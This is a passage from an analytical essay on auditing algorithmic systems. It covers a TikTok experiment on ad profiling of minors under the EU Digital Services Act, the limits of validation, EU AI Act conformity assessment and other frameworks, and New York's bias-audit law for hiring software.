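Other EU laws define advertising by its commercial purpose, and consumer law already bans hidden marketing. According to Solarova and colleagues, though, none of them specifically requires platforms to prevent the profiled delivery of commercial content to minors. The researchers sorted videos into four categories:

- Formal ads, which someone pays TikTok to distribute. TikTok adds the label "Sponsored" or "Ad".
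- Disclosed ads, in which a creator promotes a brand for payment, or a brand promotes itself, and the creator or brand uses TikTok's disclosure setting. The label reads "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content".
- Undisclosed ads, which have the same kind of content but lack the label.
- Non-ads, which have no commercial purpose.

Only formal ads fall within the legal definition.

### How the experiment worked

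The researchers created pairs of TikTok accounts, each pair with one account for a minor aged 16 or 17 and one for an adult aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, location (Germany) and interest. The researchers kept the age gap small because a 45-year-old would probably like different videos for reasons unrelated to the law. TikTok's only information about each user's age was the date of birth given at registration.

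The accounts spent a day building up their interests. A "beauty" account, for example, searched for terms such as "makeup" and "skincare", and a language model judged from the description whether each result was relevant. The account watched relevant videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. It stopped after watching 25 relevant videos or checking 51 results.

Over the next ten days, in December 2025, each account used TikTok's "For You" feed for an hour a day through the desktop website. The two accounts in a pair ran at the same time. They watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their interest and skipped the rest, while the software recorded everything that appeared. A second model then examined three frames from each video, assigned the video to one of the four categories and identified the topic of any ad.

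Four pairs took part, with interests in beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. The researchers dropped the politics pair because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes, which the second model sometimes mislabelled and people also found hard to classify. The remaining three pairs saw 7,095 videos, and the model labelled 1,346 of them (19 per cent) as containing advertising.

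To measure profiling, the researchers calculated the share of an account's ads that matched its interest. Some matching ads would appear in anyone's feed, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the share of ads on the same topic among those shown to other accounts in the same age group. The difference is the profiling effect, in percentage points. For example, 58 of the 301 formal ads that the adult fitness account saw were about fitness, or 19.3 per cent. The other two adult accounts saw 19 fitness ads among 214, or 8.9 per cent, so the profiling effect was 10.4 points. The researchers used a z-test for proportions to judge whether each difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

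### What the accounts saw

| Account | Formal ads | Profiling effect, formal ads | Disclosed ads | Undisclosed ads | Profiling effect, disclosed and undisclosed ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | −23.8 | 8 | 140 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | +16.4 | 8 | 232 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | n/a | 1 | 44 | +83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | +10.4 | 10 | 223 | +67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | +33.3 | 5 | 39 | +93.2 |
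| Gaming, adult | 208 | +14.4 | 20 | 73 | +87.3 |

The three minors saw 28 formal ads in total, and the adults saw 515. For adults, the profiling effect was statistically significant for fitness and gaming but not for beauty, where it rested on only 6 ads. The effect varied in direction among the minors. The gaming account's +33.3 points came from 3 gaming ads out of 7, compared with 2 out of 21 for the other minors. This difference is significant under the z-test, but Solarova and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from so few ads. Their caution is justified, because Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

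Disclosed ads were scarce everywhere. The minors saw only 14, and 13 of those matched their interests. Because there were so few, the researchers combined disclosed and undisclosed ads when they measured profiling.

Undisclosed ads made up 56 per cent of all ads. The minors saw 223 of them, and 204 matched their interests. The combined profiling effect for disclosed and undisclosed ads was between 84 and 93 points for the minors, and all three results were highly significant. The effect was also large for adults, at 60 to 87 points.

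The other 5,749 videos were non-ads. They made up 89 per cent of the minors' feeds and 77 per cent of the adults', so the minors saw less advertising overall. The beauty minor was an exception, with advertising in 26 per cent of her videos, compared with 23 per cent for the adult in her pair.

Solarova and colleagues report that profiling of minors in disclosed and undisclosed ads was 5 to 8 times stronger than profiling of adults in formal ads. Dividing each minor's result by that of the adult with the same interest gives about 5.3 for beauty, 8.1 for fitness and 6.5 for gaming. The beauty ratio depends on only 6 formal ads seen by the adult, so it could easily have been quite different. The underlying difference is much more secure. At least 88 per cent of the disclosed and undisclosed ads that each minor saw matched that minor's interest. Each of the other minors saw at most a handful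 of ads on the same topic, except for the beauty account, which saw 10 about fitness.

### Compliance with the rule and the behaviour it was meant to prevent

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complied with Article 28(2). The evidence is weaker than their wording suggests, but the small number of formal ads that minors saw is consistent with TikTok restricting such ads. Formal ads made up 1.2 per cent of the minors' videos and 11 per cent of the adults'. Disclosed and undisclosed ads together made up 9.9 per cent of the minors' videos and 12 per cent of the adults'. If TikTok's restrictions explain the difference in formal ads, they seem to have had little effect on advertising that falls outside the definition.

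TikTok also appears to meet Article 26(2), which requires platforms to give creators a way to declare commercial content. It has a disclosure setting, but creators often don't use it. Before the experiment, the researchers looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors and found that some influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers marked ads only with a hashtag such as "ad". TikTok's public library of commercial content lists creators' ads only if the creators have used the setting. An auditor could confirm that the setting works and read the whole library without finding any of the 223 undisclosed ads that the minors saw.

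The auditor's report would be correct about both provisions, and minors would still receive advertising that matched their interests. A platform can comply with both provisions and still breach the Act, because Article 28 also contains a general duty to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, and platforms of TikTok's size must limit systemic risks. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender system, breaches the Act.

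TikTok could reply that it did not target any of these ads, because its recommender system shows beauty videos to people who watch them, and some of those videos happen to contain ads. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms may use personal data to choose the order in which content appears. The experiment cannot rule this explanation out, because Solarova and colleagues do not report the topics of the videos without ads. If 90 per cent of those were also about beauty, TikTok was treating commercial videos like any others.

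This reply matters more for the remedy than for the child, who sees advertising that suits her profile either way. To stop that targeting, TikTok would have to recognise unlabelled commercial videos and recommend them differently from ordinary ones. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its purpose, require platforms to correct missing labels, and extend the ban on profiling to everything the new definition covers.

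The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November, would solve only part of the problem. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), influencers would have to disclose the commercial intent of each promotional post, using the platform's own disclosure tool when they post on a platform. The proposal would also ban other traders from profiling minors for ads, but it exempts platforms that the existing ban already covers. On that reading, an influencer who obeyed the new law would disclose a video that previously went undisclosed, but TikTok could still recommend it based on a minor's profile. The separate KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would regulate recommender systems for minors and might do more.

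### How far to trust the experiment

The experiment covered three minors' accounts on one platform, in one country, for ten days. The z-test treats each ad as independent evidence, but the 148 disclosed and undisclosed ads in the beauty minor's feed all came from one account, and each video she liked probably influenced the ones that followed. The very small p-values therefore overstate the strength of the evidence about minors in general. It is more reassuring that all three accounts showed the same very strong pattern.

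Each account also liked and bookmarked every video on a single topic, apparently including ads, and skipped everything else. A real teenager interested in make-up, football and her friends' jokes would give TikTok a less consistent signal, and Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that single-interest accounts may not reflect how the system treats real adolescents. They still consider the findings generalisable to other topics and locations, which goes further than the data support, particularly as one of the four topics they tried was too difficult to label.

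The results also depend on the model that labelled the videos. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and the model's labels matched one researcher's in 90.3 per cent of cases and the other's in 88.5 per cent. Random errors at that rate could not produce effects of 84 points or more. But the sample took up to five videos per category from each account, so it included only about 30 of the 5,749 videos that the model had labelled as non-ads. If 5 per cent of those 5,749 labels were wrong, the model missed nearly 290 ads.

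A more awkward problem is that neither the model nor the researchers had information on whether anyone had been paid. The model's instructions were to look for signs such as product names, prices and brand endorsements. A teenager's enthusiastic review of a lipstick she bought herself has several of these signs, and gaming videos almost always feature a product. Some of the "undisclosed ads" may therefore be ordinary videos about things people like. Such mistakes would tend to match the account's interest, which would inflate the profiling effect. Having people check the same videos would not reveal these mistakes.

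Findings about a platform can also go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) reran earlier experiments on what shapes the "For You" feed. This took roughly nine person-months because TikTok's website had changed and the original methods had flaws. One earlier study had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 the strongest influence was how long the account watched a video. Changing only the metric could produce completely different findings. Data that the researchers requested from TikTok about their own accounts suggested that the recommender may have ignored some likes and follows. Several of these researchers worked on the advertising experiment, which also used the website, so they knew these risks. Their own short-term repeats had given consistent results, which suggests that such findings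 can be reliable for the period they cover.

Behavioural evidence is better at showing that something happens than that it never does. The minors' feeds contained 204 undisclosed ads that matched their interests, and even if many of the labels are wrong, it would be hard to argue that minors never receive such ads. The 28 formal ads cannot show that TikTok never profiles minors in its formal advertising, and the fitness minor saw no formal ads, so that account provides no evidence of how TikTok would choose them. An auditor trying to rule out such profiling would need many more accounts and would probably also have to examine how the advertising system uses age.

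Even good data does not settle what counts as acceptable behaviour. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated, so a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had analysed the same records but used different criteria for fairness.

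### When a regulator prescribes the test

Solarova and colleagues want the annual audits under the Digital Services Act to include experiments like theirs. Suppose the Commission agreed and required every platform to show a profiling effect for minors of no more than 5 points in a ten-day test with three pairs of accounts. The recordings of each platform's behaviour would then also be compliance evidence.

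Prescribing the test would stop EY and KPMG from checking the same provision in such different ways, and would let a reader compare one platform with another. But a platform that knew the test could improve its results on the topics and new accounts used in it without changing much for anyone else. Vadlamani and colleagues mention a dispute from the 1990s in which Sun Microsystems was accused of engineering its software to do well on a benchmark called CaffeineMark.

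People may also read more into the required data than it can support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and every "disengagement", roughly a time when a human driver took over from the automated system. The reports record real behaviour, and outsiders have used them to rank companies. But a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco, even if its cars are worse.

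Federal crash reports have related weaknesses. Several reports may describe the same crash, some details remain unverified, and the reports omit the total distance the cars drove. Lin and colleagues regard a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars as stronger evidence because it compared crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. But the mileage came from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, and often only the operator has the data needed for a fair comparison.

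A regulator could make a prescribed test harder to game by changing the topics and accounts each year and keeping them secret until the test is over. But Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeating the same published method over time, so that a change in the results reveals a change in the platform. A compromise might be to keep some accounts the same each year and change the others. If results improved for the fixed accounts but not for the new ones, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the platform had fitted its behaviour to the test.

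## The limits within which a system is validated

A regulator that prescribes a test has to fix its topics, accounts and length, and the result holds only within them. The same is true of any audit, whoever chose the test. An auditor can put the conclusion in this form:

> For every case in domain D, under assumptions A, version V meets requirement R.

### Reading the form

For the letter tool, the domain D is urgent, typed referral letters about adults. The version V is the release that the auditor examined, with its cut-off score and other settings. The requirement R is the limit of 1 missed letter in 1,000. The assumptions A are claims that the auditor relied on without checking, for instance that letters reach the tool complete, or that the doctors who labelled the test letters as urgent were right.

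D and A both restrict the conclusion, but in different ways. A handwritten letter lies outside D, so the conclusion does not cover it but still holds for typed letters. If a scanner cuts the last page off every letter, an assumption in A is false, and the hospital can no longer rely on the conclusion for any letter. A missed letter does not contradict the audit in either case, because the auditor made no claim about those conditions.

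The words "for every case" suit a requirement that each letter can meet or fail by itself, such as "the tool gives an answer within a minute". A miss rate belongs to the letters as a group. If p(x) is the share of urgent letters that are of kind x, and m(x) is the proportion of that kind that the tool misses, then

miss rate = Σ p(x) × m(x)

where the sum runs over all the kinds of letter in D. The rate depends on the mix of letters as well as on the tool. A full description of D therefore includes how common each kind of letter is, which is easy to leave out.

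Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that standards define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". For such a system, R would have to specify how much variation is acceptable, for example by requiring the miss rate to stay within the limit on each of five runs.

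The emotion recognition project described earlier reached a similarly limited conclusion. Autischer and colleagues found that their improved system met the Fraunhofer criteria for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They had rated other dimensions as medium risk too, but lacked the time to examine them. The remaining four dimensions are autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection. Reporting that the system "passed the Fraunhofer assessment" would overstate the team's finding by implying that it met the criteria for all six.

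### Five kinds of limit

Each of the following examples changes one fact about the hospital. The audit stays correct every time, and the tool lets patients down.

The tool's purpose can change. Suppose the hospital starts using its urgency scores to decide which urgent patient a doctor sees first. The auditor checked only whether each urgent letter's score passed the cut-off. A letter about a suspicious mole might score 95 and a letter about early signs of sepsis 80. Both pass, so both count as successes in the audit, but the patient with signs of sepsis now waits behind the patient with the mole.

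A change in the inputs, or in the population they come from, can be harder to notice. Suppose the tool misses 1 in 20 urgent letters longer than three pages and none of the others. At the time of the audit, only 1 urgent letter in 1,000 is that long, so the overall miss rate is 1 in 20,000. Then a neighbouring clinic closes, its patients move to the hospital, and their long letters make up a tenth of all urgent letters. The miss rate rises to 1 in 200, five times the limit. Every letter is still a typed referral letter about an adult, so comparing the new letters with the wording of the audit report would not reveal the problem.

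The measure and its threshold may also limit what the validation shows. The auditor counted a letter as caught if the tool flagged it, and did not record how long that took. If the tool takes four days to flag letters in busy weeks, those letters still count as caught. The threshold also does not take into account which letters are missed. The specification allows about 10 misses a year at this hospital, and the tool would still meet it if all 10 concerned suspected sepsis.

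Validation is also limited to the part of the system that the auditor examined. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, sort checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product in use. Suppose the auditor read only the flags in the tool's log. If the link between the tool and the staff inbox fails after six in the evening, the log still shows a flag for every urgent letter, but staff see no flag on those that arrive during the failure.

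Finally, validation covers only the version tested and the period in which it was tested. If the supplier built the tool on another company's language model, that company may replace the model overnight. The hospital's screen would still show release 4.2, but the system would no longer be the one the auditor tested. A tool that nobody has altered can also fail if a new disease appears and doctors begin to describe symptoms that were not urgent a year before.

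### Limits that nobody wrote down

The report limits the audit to typed letters about adults, so a receptionist holding a handwritten letter can see that the audit does not cover it. The audit also assumes that letters arrive complete, but the report does not say so. If asked, the auditor would have readily confirmed this assumption, and a sentence in the report would have made it a stated limit.

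A system can be validated within limits that nobody has thought of. Suppose a tool that flags urgent referral letters has learned to rely on phrases such as "I am very worried about this man." If doctors then started drafting their letters with AI assistants that turned such phrases into neutral prose, the tool would begin to miss urgent letters. Asking the auditor to list all the assumptions would not have helped, because nobody involved had imagined letters written this way.

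Whether a limit is unimagined depends on whom one asks. The supplier's engineers may know that the tool relies on certain phrases, and another hospital may already have had the problem. An auditor can therefore turn some unimagined limits into stated ones by interviewing engineers and reading other people's incident reports. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers publish a statement of evaluation scope, listing the functions tested, the interactions not tested, and a schedule for extending the coverage. Writing the statement would probably reveal unstated assumptions, but it could not list limits that nobody has thought of. An auditor needs other ways to look for those, such as observing the system in use.

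### How the EU AI Act draws the limits

The main testing duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A letter tool would belong to the second group if it counted as a medical device and needed an outside assessment under medical device law.

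The central concept is the system's intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the two European bodies that write standards for the Act, reproduces the legal definition, which is the use intended by the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market), including the context and conditions of use. The provider thus largely chooses D. However, the definition takes into account sales materials and statements as well as the instructions for use and the technical documentation. A provider that mentions only typed letters in its manual but promises in its brochure to sort "all your referrals" would have trouble arguing that handwritten letters fell outside the purpose.

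The Act also covers some uses outside D, under the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee. The draft standard adds that misuse may be unintentional. A receptionist who feeds the tool handwritten letters because the inbox is full is misusing it in this sense. A provider is not excused by having failed to consider a misuse it could reasonably have foreseen. Letters drafted by AI assistants might have been hard to foresee a few years ago, but a provider should foresee them now.

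The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the provision as it stood in July 2026, sets out the risk management that the Act requires throughout a system's life. The provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
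- evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after the sale;
- take measures against the risks, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to evaluate misuse, but does not expressly require it to test the system under misuse. The article is also not entirely clear about what must follow from the evaluation. One paragraph ties the protective measures to risks identified under intended use, while a later one covers reducing the risks evaluated under all the steps. The second reading better fits the Act's explanatory Recital 65, which calls for measures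 in light of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and includes risks from the interaction between a system and its environment.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions, but the Act sets no figure. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, a proposal for how regulators and companies can learn from applying the Act, report that for accuracy, bias, robustness and explainability there is no consensus on what threshold counts as compliance in a given context. They expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement. They write that an engineer told to assess robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state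 of the art, and that neither can easily check the other's work.

The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. One supplier of letter tools could choose a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 and another 1 in 100, and both could follow the standard. An authority could still object that 1 in 100 was not appropriate for urgent patients, but it would have no specified limit to cite.

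The type of check also varies between duties. Buscemi and colleagues (2025) translate the Act into concrete checks and label each as a control or a test. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests, such as stress testing and attacks by a team trying to break the system. For human oversight, all seven are controls, including the check that a person can take over from the system at any time. An assessor who followed the mapping exactly could confirm that the hospital's staff are able to overrule the tool without measuring how often they notice when it should be overruled.

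The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets one limit in law by banning systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as other systems when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider cannot avoid the ban by describing the product as a general image editor. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

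### Internal control and outside assessment

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must show that the system meets the requirements. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and the European Commission's *Article 43* describes who carries it out.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
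| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | The provider |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to examine a provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Under internal control, the provider examines these itself and declares compliance "on its sole responsibility", according to the Act's Annex VI as reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*. For most systems in Annex III, the same company therefore defines the intended purpose, chooses the metrics and thresholds, runs the tests and judges the outcome. ISO calls this a first-party audit. It has some value because a false declaration exposes the company to penalties, but nobody outside the company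 has to examine the limits before the system goes on sale. The Commission can move these systems to outside assessment, and when doing so must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### What a harmonised standard proves

Many providers will rely on harmonised standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write them and reviews each one after publication. If a standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the provider must still comply, but the presumption shifts the burden of evidence. The provider can point to a method the EU has already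 accepted instead of defending its own in detail.

So far the EU has cited only one such standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the EU cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation runs its work. A provider can therefore obtain a presumption that it manages its AI properly, but not yet that its system is accurate.

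The other standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that deadlines in April and August 2025 were missed and says the remaining standards are still in development. The draft on risk management went out for comment in 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German consultation. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards and 35 in development from the committee responsible, but the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, and they do not have the same legal weight as EN 18286.

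The delay could decide who checks some systems. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so the provider of a high-risk system like the one Autischer and colleagues self-certified may use internal control only if it can apply harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's requirements. If neither exists when the rules begin to apply, the provider will have to go to a notified body. Once the standards arrive, a provider that follows them in full will not need a notified body, so it matters what the standards contain and who writes them. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to make the development of the standards more open.

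The Digital Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the rules, most of which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. No provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment yet, so there is no record of how strictly notified bodies or providers apply it.

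### After the system is on the market

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after the sale. They must collect and review experience from use so that they can correct faults quickly, and they must tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They use the results in their risk management under Article 9. Monitoring is the duty in the Act most likely to reveal a limit that nobody had thought of, because it does not depend on anyone having predicted the problem.

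How well it works will depend on the monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a single template, but the Digital Omnibus replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation, which makes sense because a supplier of letter tools needs different data from a maker of hiring software. But this flexibility will also make it harder to compare two suppliers of letter tools, since one may track missed letters and the other only customer complaints.

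The Act limits an assessment to a version as well. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same hospital keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning after the sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The supplier could declare in advance that the tool will adjust its cut-off between two stated values, and an adjustment within that range would not count as a substantial modification. In effect, V then stands for a range of versions, and the first assessment is convincing only if the provider tested both ends.

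A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore be using a letter tool in 2031 that has never been through the Act's assessment, and the supplier would have a reason not to improve its design.

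### Three frameworks outside the Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. *MARLA* describes the framework's four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as a cycle within a single organisation. Under Measure, the organisation should show that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which it was developed. It should also record the risks it will not or cannot measure. For example, a hospital might write: "We tested the tool on letters from 12 city practices. We do not know how it performs on letters from rural ones."

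That sentence is more useful to a reader than many certificates. But the framework sets no pass mark, and nobody has to check whether the hospital followed it, so the hospital could write the sentence and still use the tool on rural letters.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing records with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance, launched it in 2025. To get a certificate, a company needs an audit of its controls, and outsiders must test its agent at least every three months. The tests include attempts to trick the agent and checks for harmful answers, invented facts and improper use of its tools.

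The standard also treats "out-of-scope" output as a failure in itself. Suppose the letter tool became an agent that answered patients' questions about their appointments. A tester would ask it what dose of a medicine to take, and the agent would fail if it gave one. The audit therefore tests whether the system stays within its intended use, but the company still defines the scope, and testers can only try the out-of-scope requests they think of.

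Car makers have worked on the same problem for longer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although no part of the car is broken, for instance when a camera takes the low sun on a wet road for an obstacle and the car brakes hard. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
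| Known | The system handles the scenario, and tests confirm it | The manufacturer changes the design or restricts the use until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | Nobody has noticed the scenario, and it does no harm | The manufacturer searches for such scenarios through varied simulation, long test drives and reports from the road |

The aim is to shrink the hazardous groups. Once a search finds a hazardous scenario, it is known and the engineers can work on it. The standard allows for some scenarios remaining unknown, but requires the manufacturer to argue that the risk from them is low enough. In the hospital example, a letter with a missing page becomes a known hazard once someone writes down the assumption, while letters drafted by AI assistants were an unknown hazard until the first patient was harmed.

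Engineers call the D of an automated car its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 90 km/h. A car can often detect that it is leaving this domain and hand control to the driver or stop, so the limit is built into the product. Similarly, a letter tool could refuse handwritten letters and send them to a nurse. An auditor could then test the refusal, which would protect patients better than a limit stated only in a report. But the tool can only refuse letters it recognises as different, and the smooth letters from an AI assistant would look ordinary.

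| Framework | What organisations must or should test | Who chooses the tests | Behaviour outside the intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Consistent performance for the intended purpose, and compliance with the Act's requirements | The provider, with help from standards where they exist | The provider must evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Validity, reliability, safety and other qualities, in conditions like those of real use | The organisation | The organisation should document how far results generalise |
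| AIUC-1 (voluntary certificate) | Resistance to attack, harmful or invented answers, misuse of tools | The standard sets the categories; the company's own list of risks and the outside testers shape the cases | Testers check whether the agent stays within its scope |
| ISO 21448 | Known hazardous scenarios, and a search for unknown ones | The manufacturer | The manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse and set the limits of the driving domain |

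Under all four, the party with most to gain from a good result has a lot of influence over the limits. This is practical, since the provider usually knows the system best, but an outside reader should still look at the domain before the result. A miss rate of zero on short letters from 12 practices may be less impressive than a rate of 1 in 2,000 on everything the hospital receives.

### The case for fixed criteria

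An audit needs limits, even though much can go wrong outside them. There is no end to the letters, uses and future versions that an auditor might examine, so an audit without limits could never finish, and no number of tests could settle the claim that "the tool works".

Setting the criteria before the test also stops people from changing them after they have seen the result. Suppose the tool had missed 5 of the 3,000 letters, or 1.7 in 1,000, which is over the limit. The supplier might then argue that 3 of the 5 were not really urgent. Excluding those 3 would leave 2 missed out of 2,997, and the tool would pass. The supplier may be right about those letters. But if the doctors had agreed on what "urgent" meant before the test, nobody would have to decide this knowing which answer lets the tool pass.

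Comparing systems also requires defined parameters. If three suppliers each test their tools on letters of their own choosing, a hospital learns little from the three miss rates. Bisconti and Galisai warn that without shared standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors could hardly compare the evidence. They want general standards to define the testing methods and separate profiles for each sector to set the thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable in moderating online posts would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A profile for clinical tools might require a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases caught), a minimum specificity (the share of other cases correctly left alone), and accurate confidence scores across demographic groups.

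That division of labour seems right, but someone has to choose the numbers, and choosing them too early is risky. Buscemi and colleagues deliberately leave thresholds out of *MARLA*, citing the risk of premature standardisation. They note that an assessor may learn little about a diagnostic tool from a robustness result for a finance chatbot. A threshold can also be exact and easy to check but measure the wrong thing, a complaint critics have made about New York City's bias audits of hiring software. Setting thresholds for narrow uses first, with a date for reviewing them, would help, since a criterion has to stay fixed during an audit but can change before the next one.

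The audited party is entitled to know the criteria in advance. A supplier that designed its tool to miss no more than 1 letter in 1,000, and met that limit, could reasonably object if the auditor failed it for slow flags that no criterion mentioned. The auditor should still report the slow flags because they put patients at risk. The hospital can then act at once, and whoever sets the criteria can add a time limit before the next audit.

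## When the required measure misses the harm

A fixed threshold helps only if it applies to the right quantity. The validity of a measure, as distinct from the validation of a system, is how closely the quantity an audit reports tracks the property people care about. Two auditors could agree exactly on the hospital tool's miss rate, but the rate doesn't reflect how ill the missed patients are, so it may be a poor measure of harm.

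In the TikTok experiment, a legal definition left out most of the advertising that minors saw. New York City's Local Law 144 directly addresses the harm people worry about, discrimination by hiring software, but it also specifies how auditors must measure it.

### What the law asks auditors to calculate

New York became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems when the law took effect in July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's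 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, such as Black women. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set out the three quantities involved:

- The selection rate applies to tools that advance or reject people. It is the number of people in a group whom the tool selects, divided by the number who applied.
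- The scoring rate applies to tools that give scores. It is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample.
- The impact ratio is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

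American regulators often compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to have the ratio measured but sets no threshold for the result, so no tool can pass or fail the audit. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may well be breaking others.

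### Applicants of unknown sex

The ratio includes only applicants whose sex or race the auditor knows. Suppose another 50 women applied for the same job without stating their sex. The men's selection rate stays at 0.5. If the tool rejected all 50 women, it selected 40 women out of 150, and the women's ratio is 0.53. If it selected all 50, it selected 90 out of 150, and the ratio is 1.2. A published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a tool that strongly favours men and with one that favours women.

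Gerchick and colleagues apply the same reasoning to real audits. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

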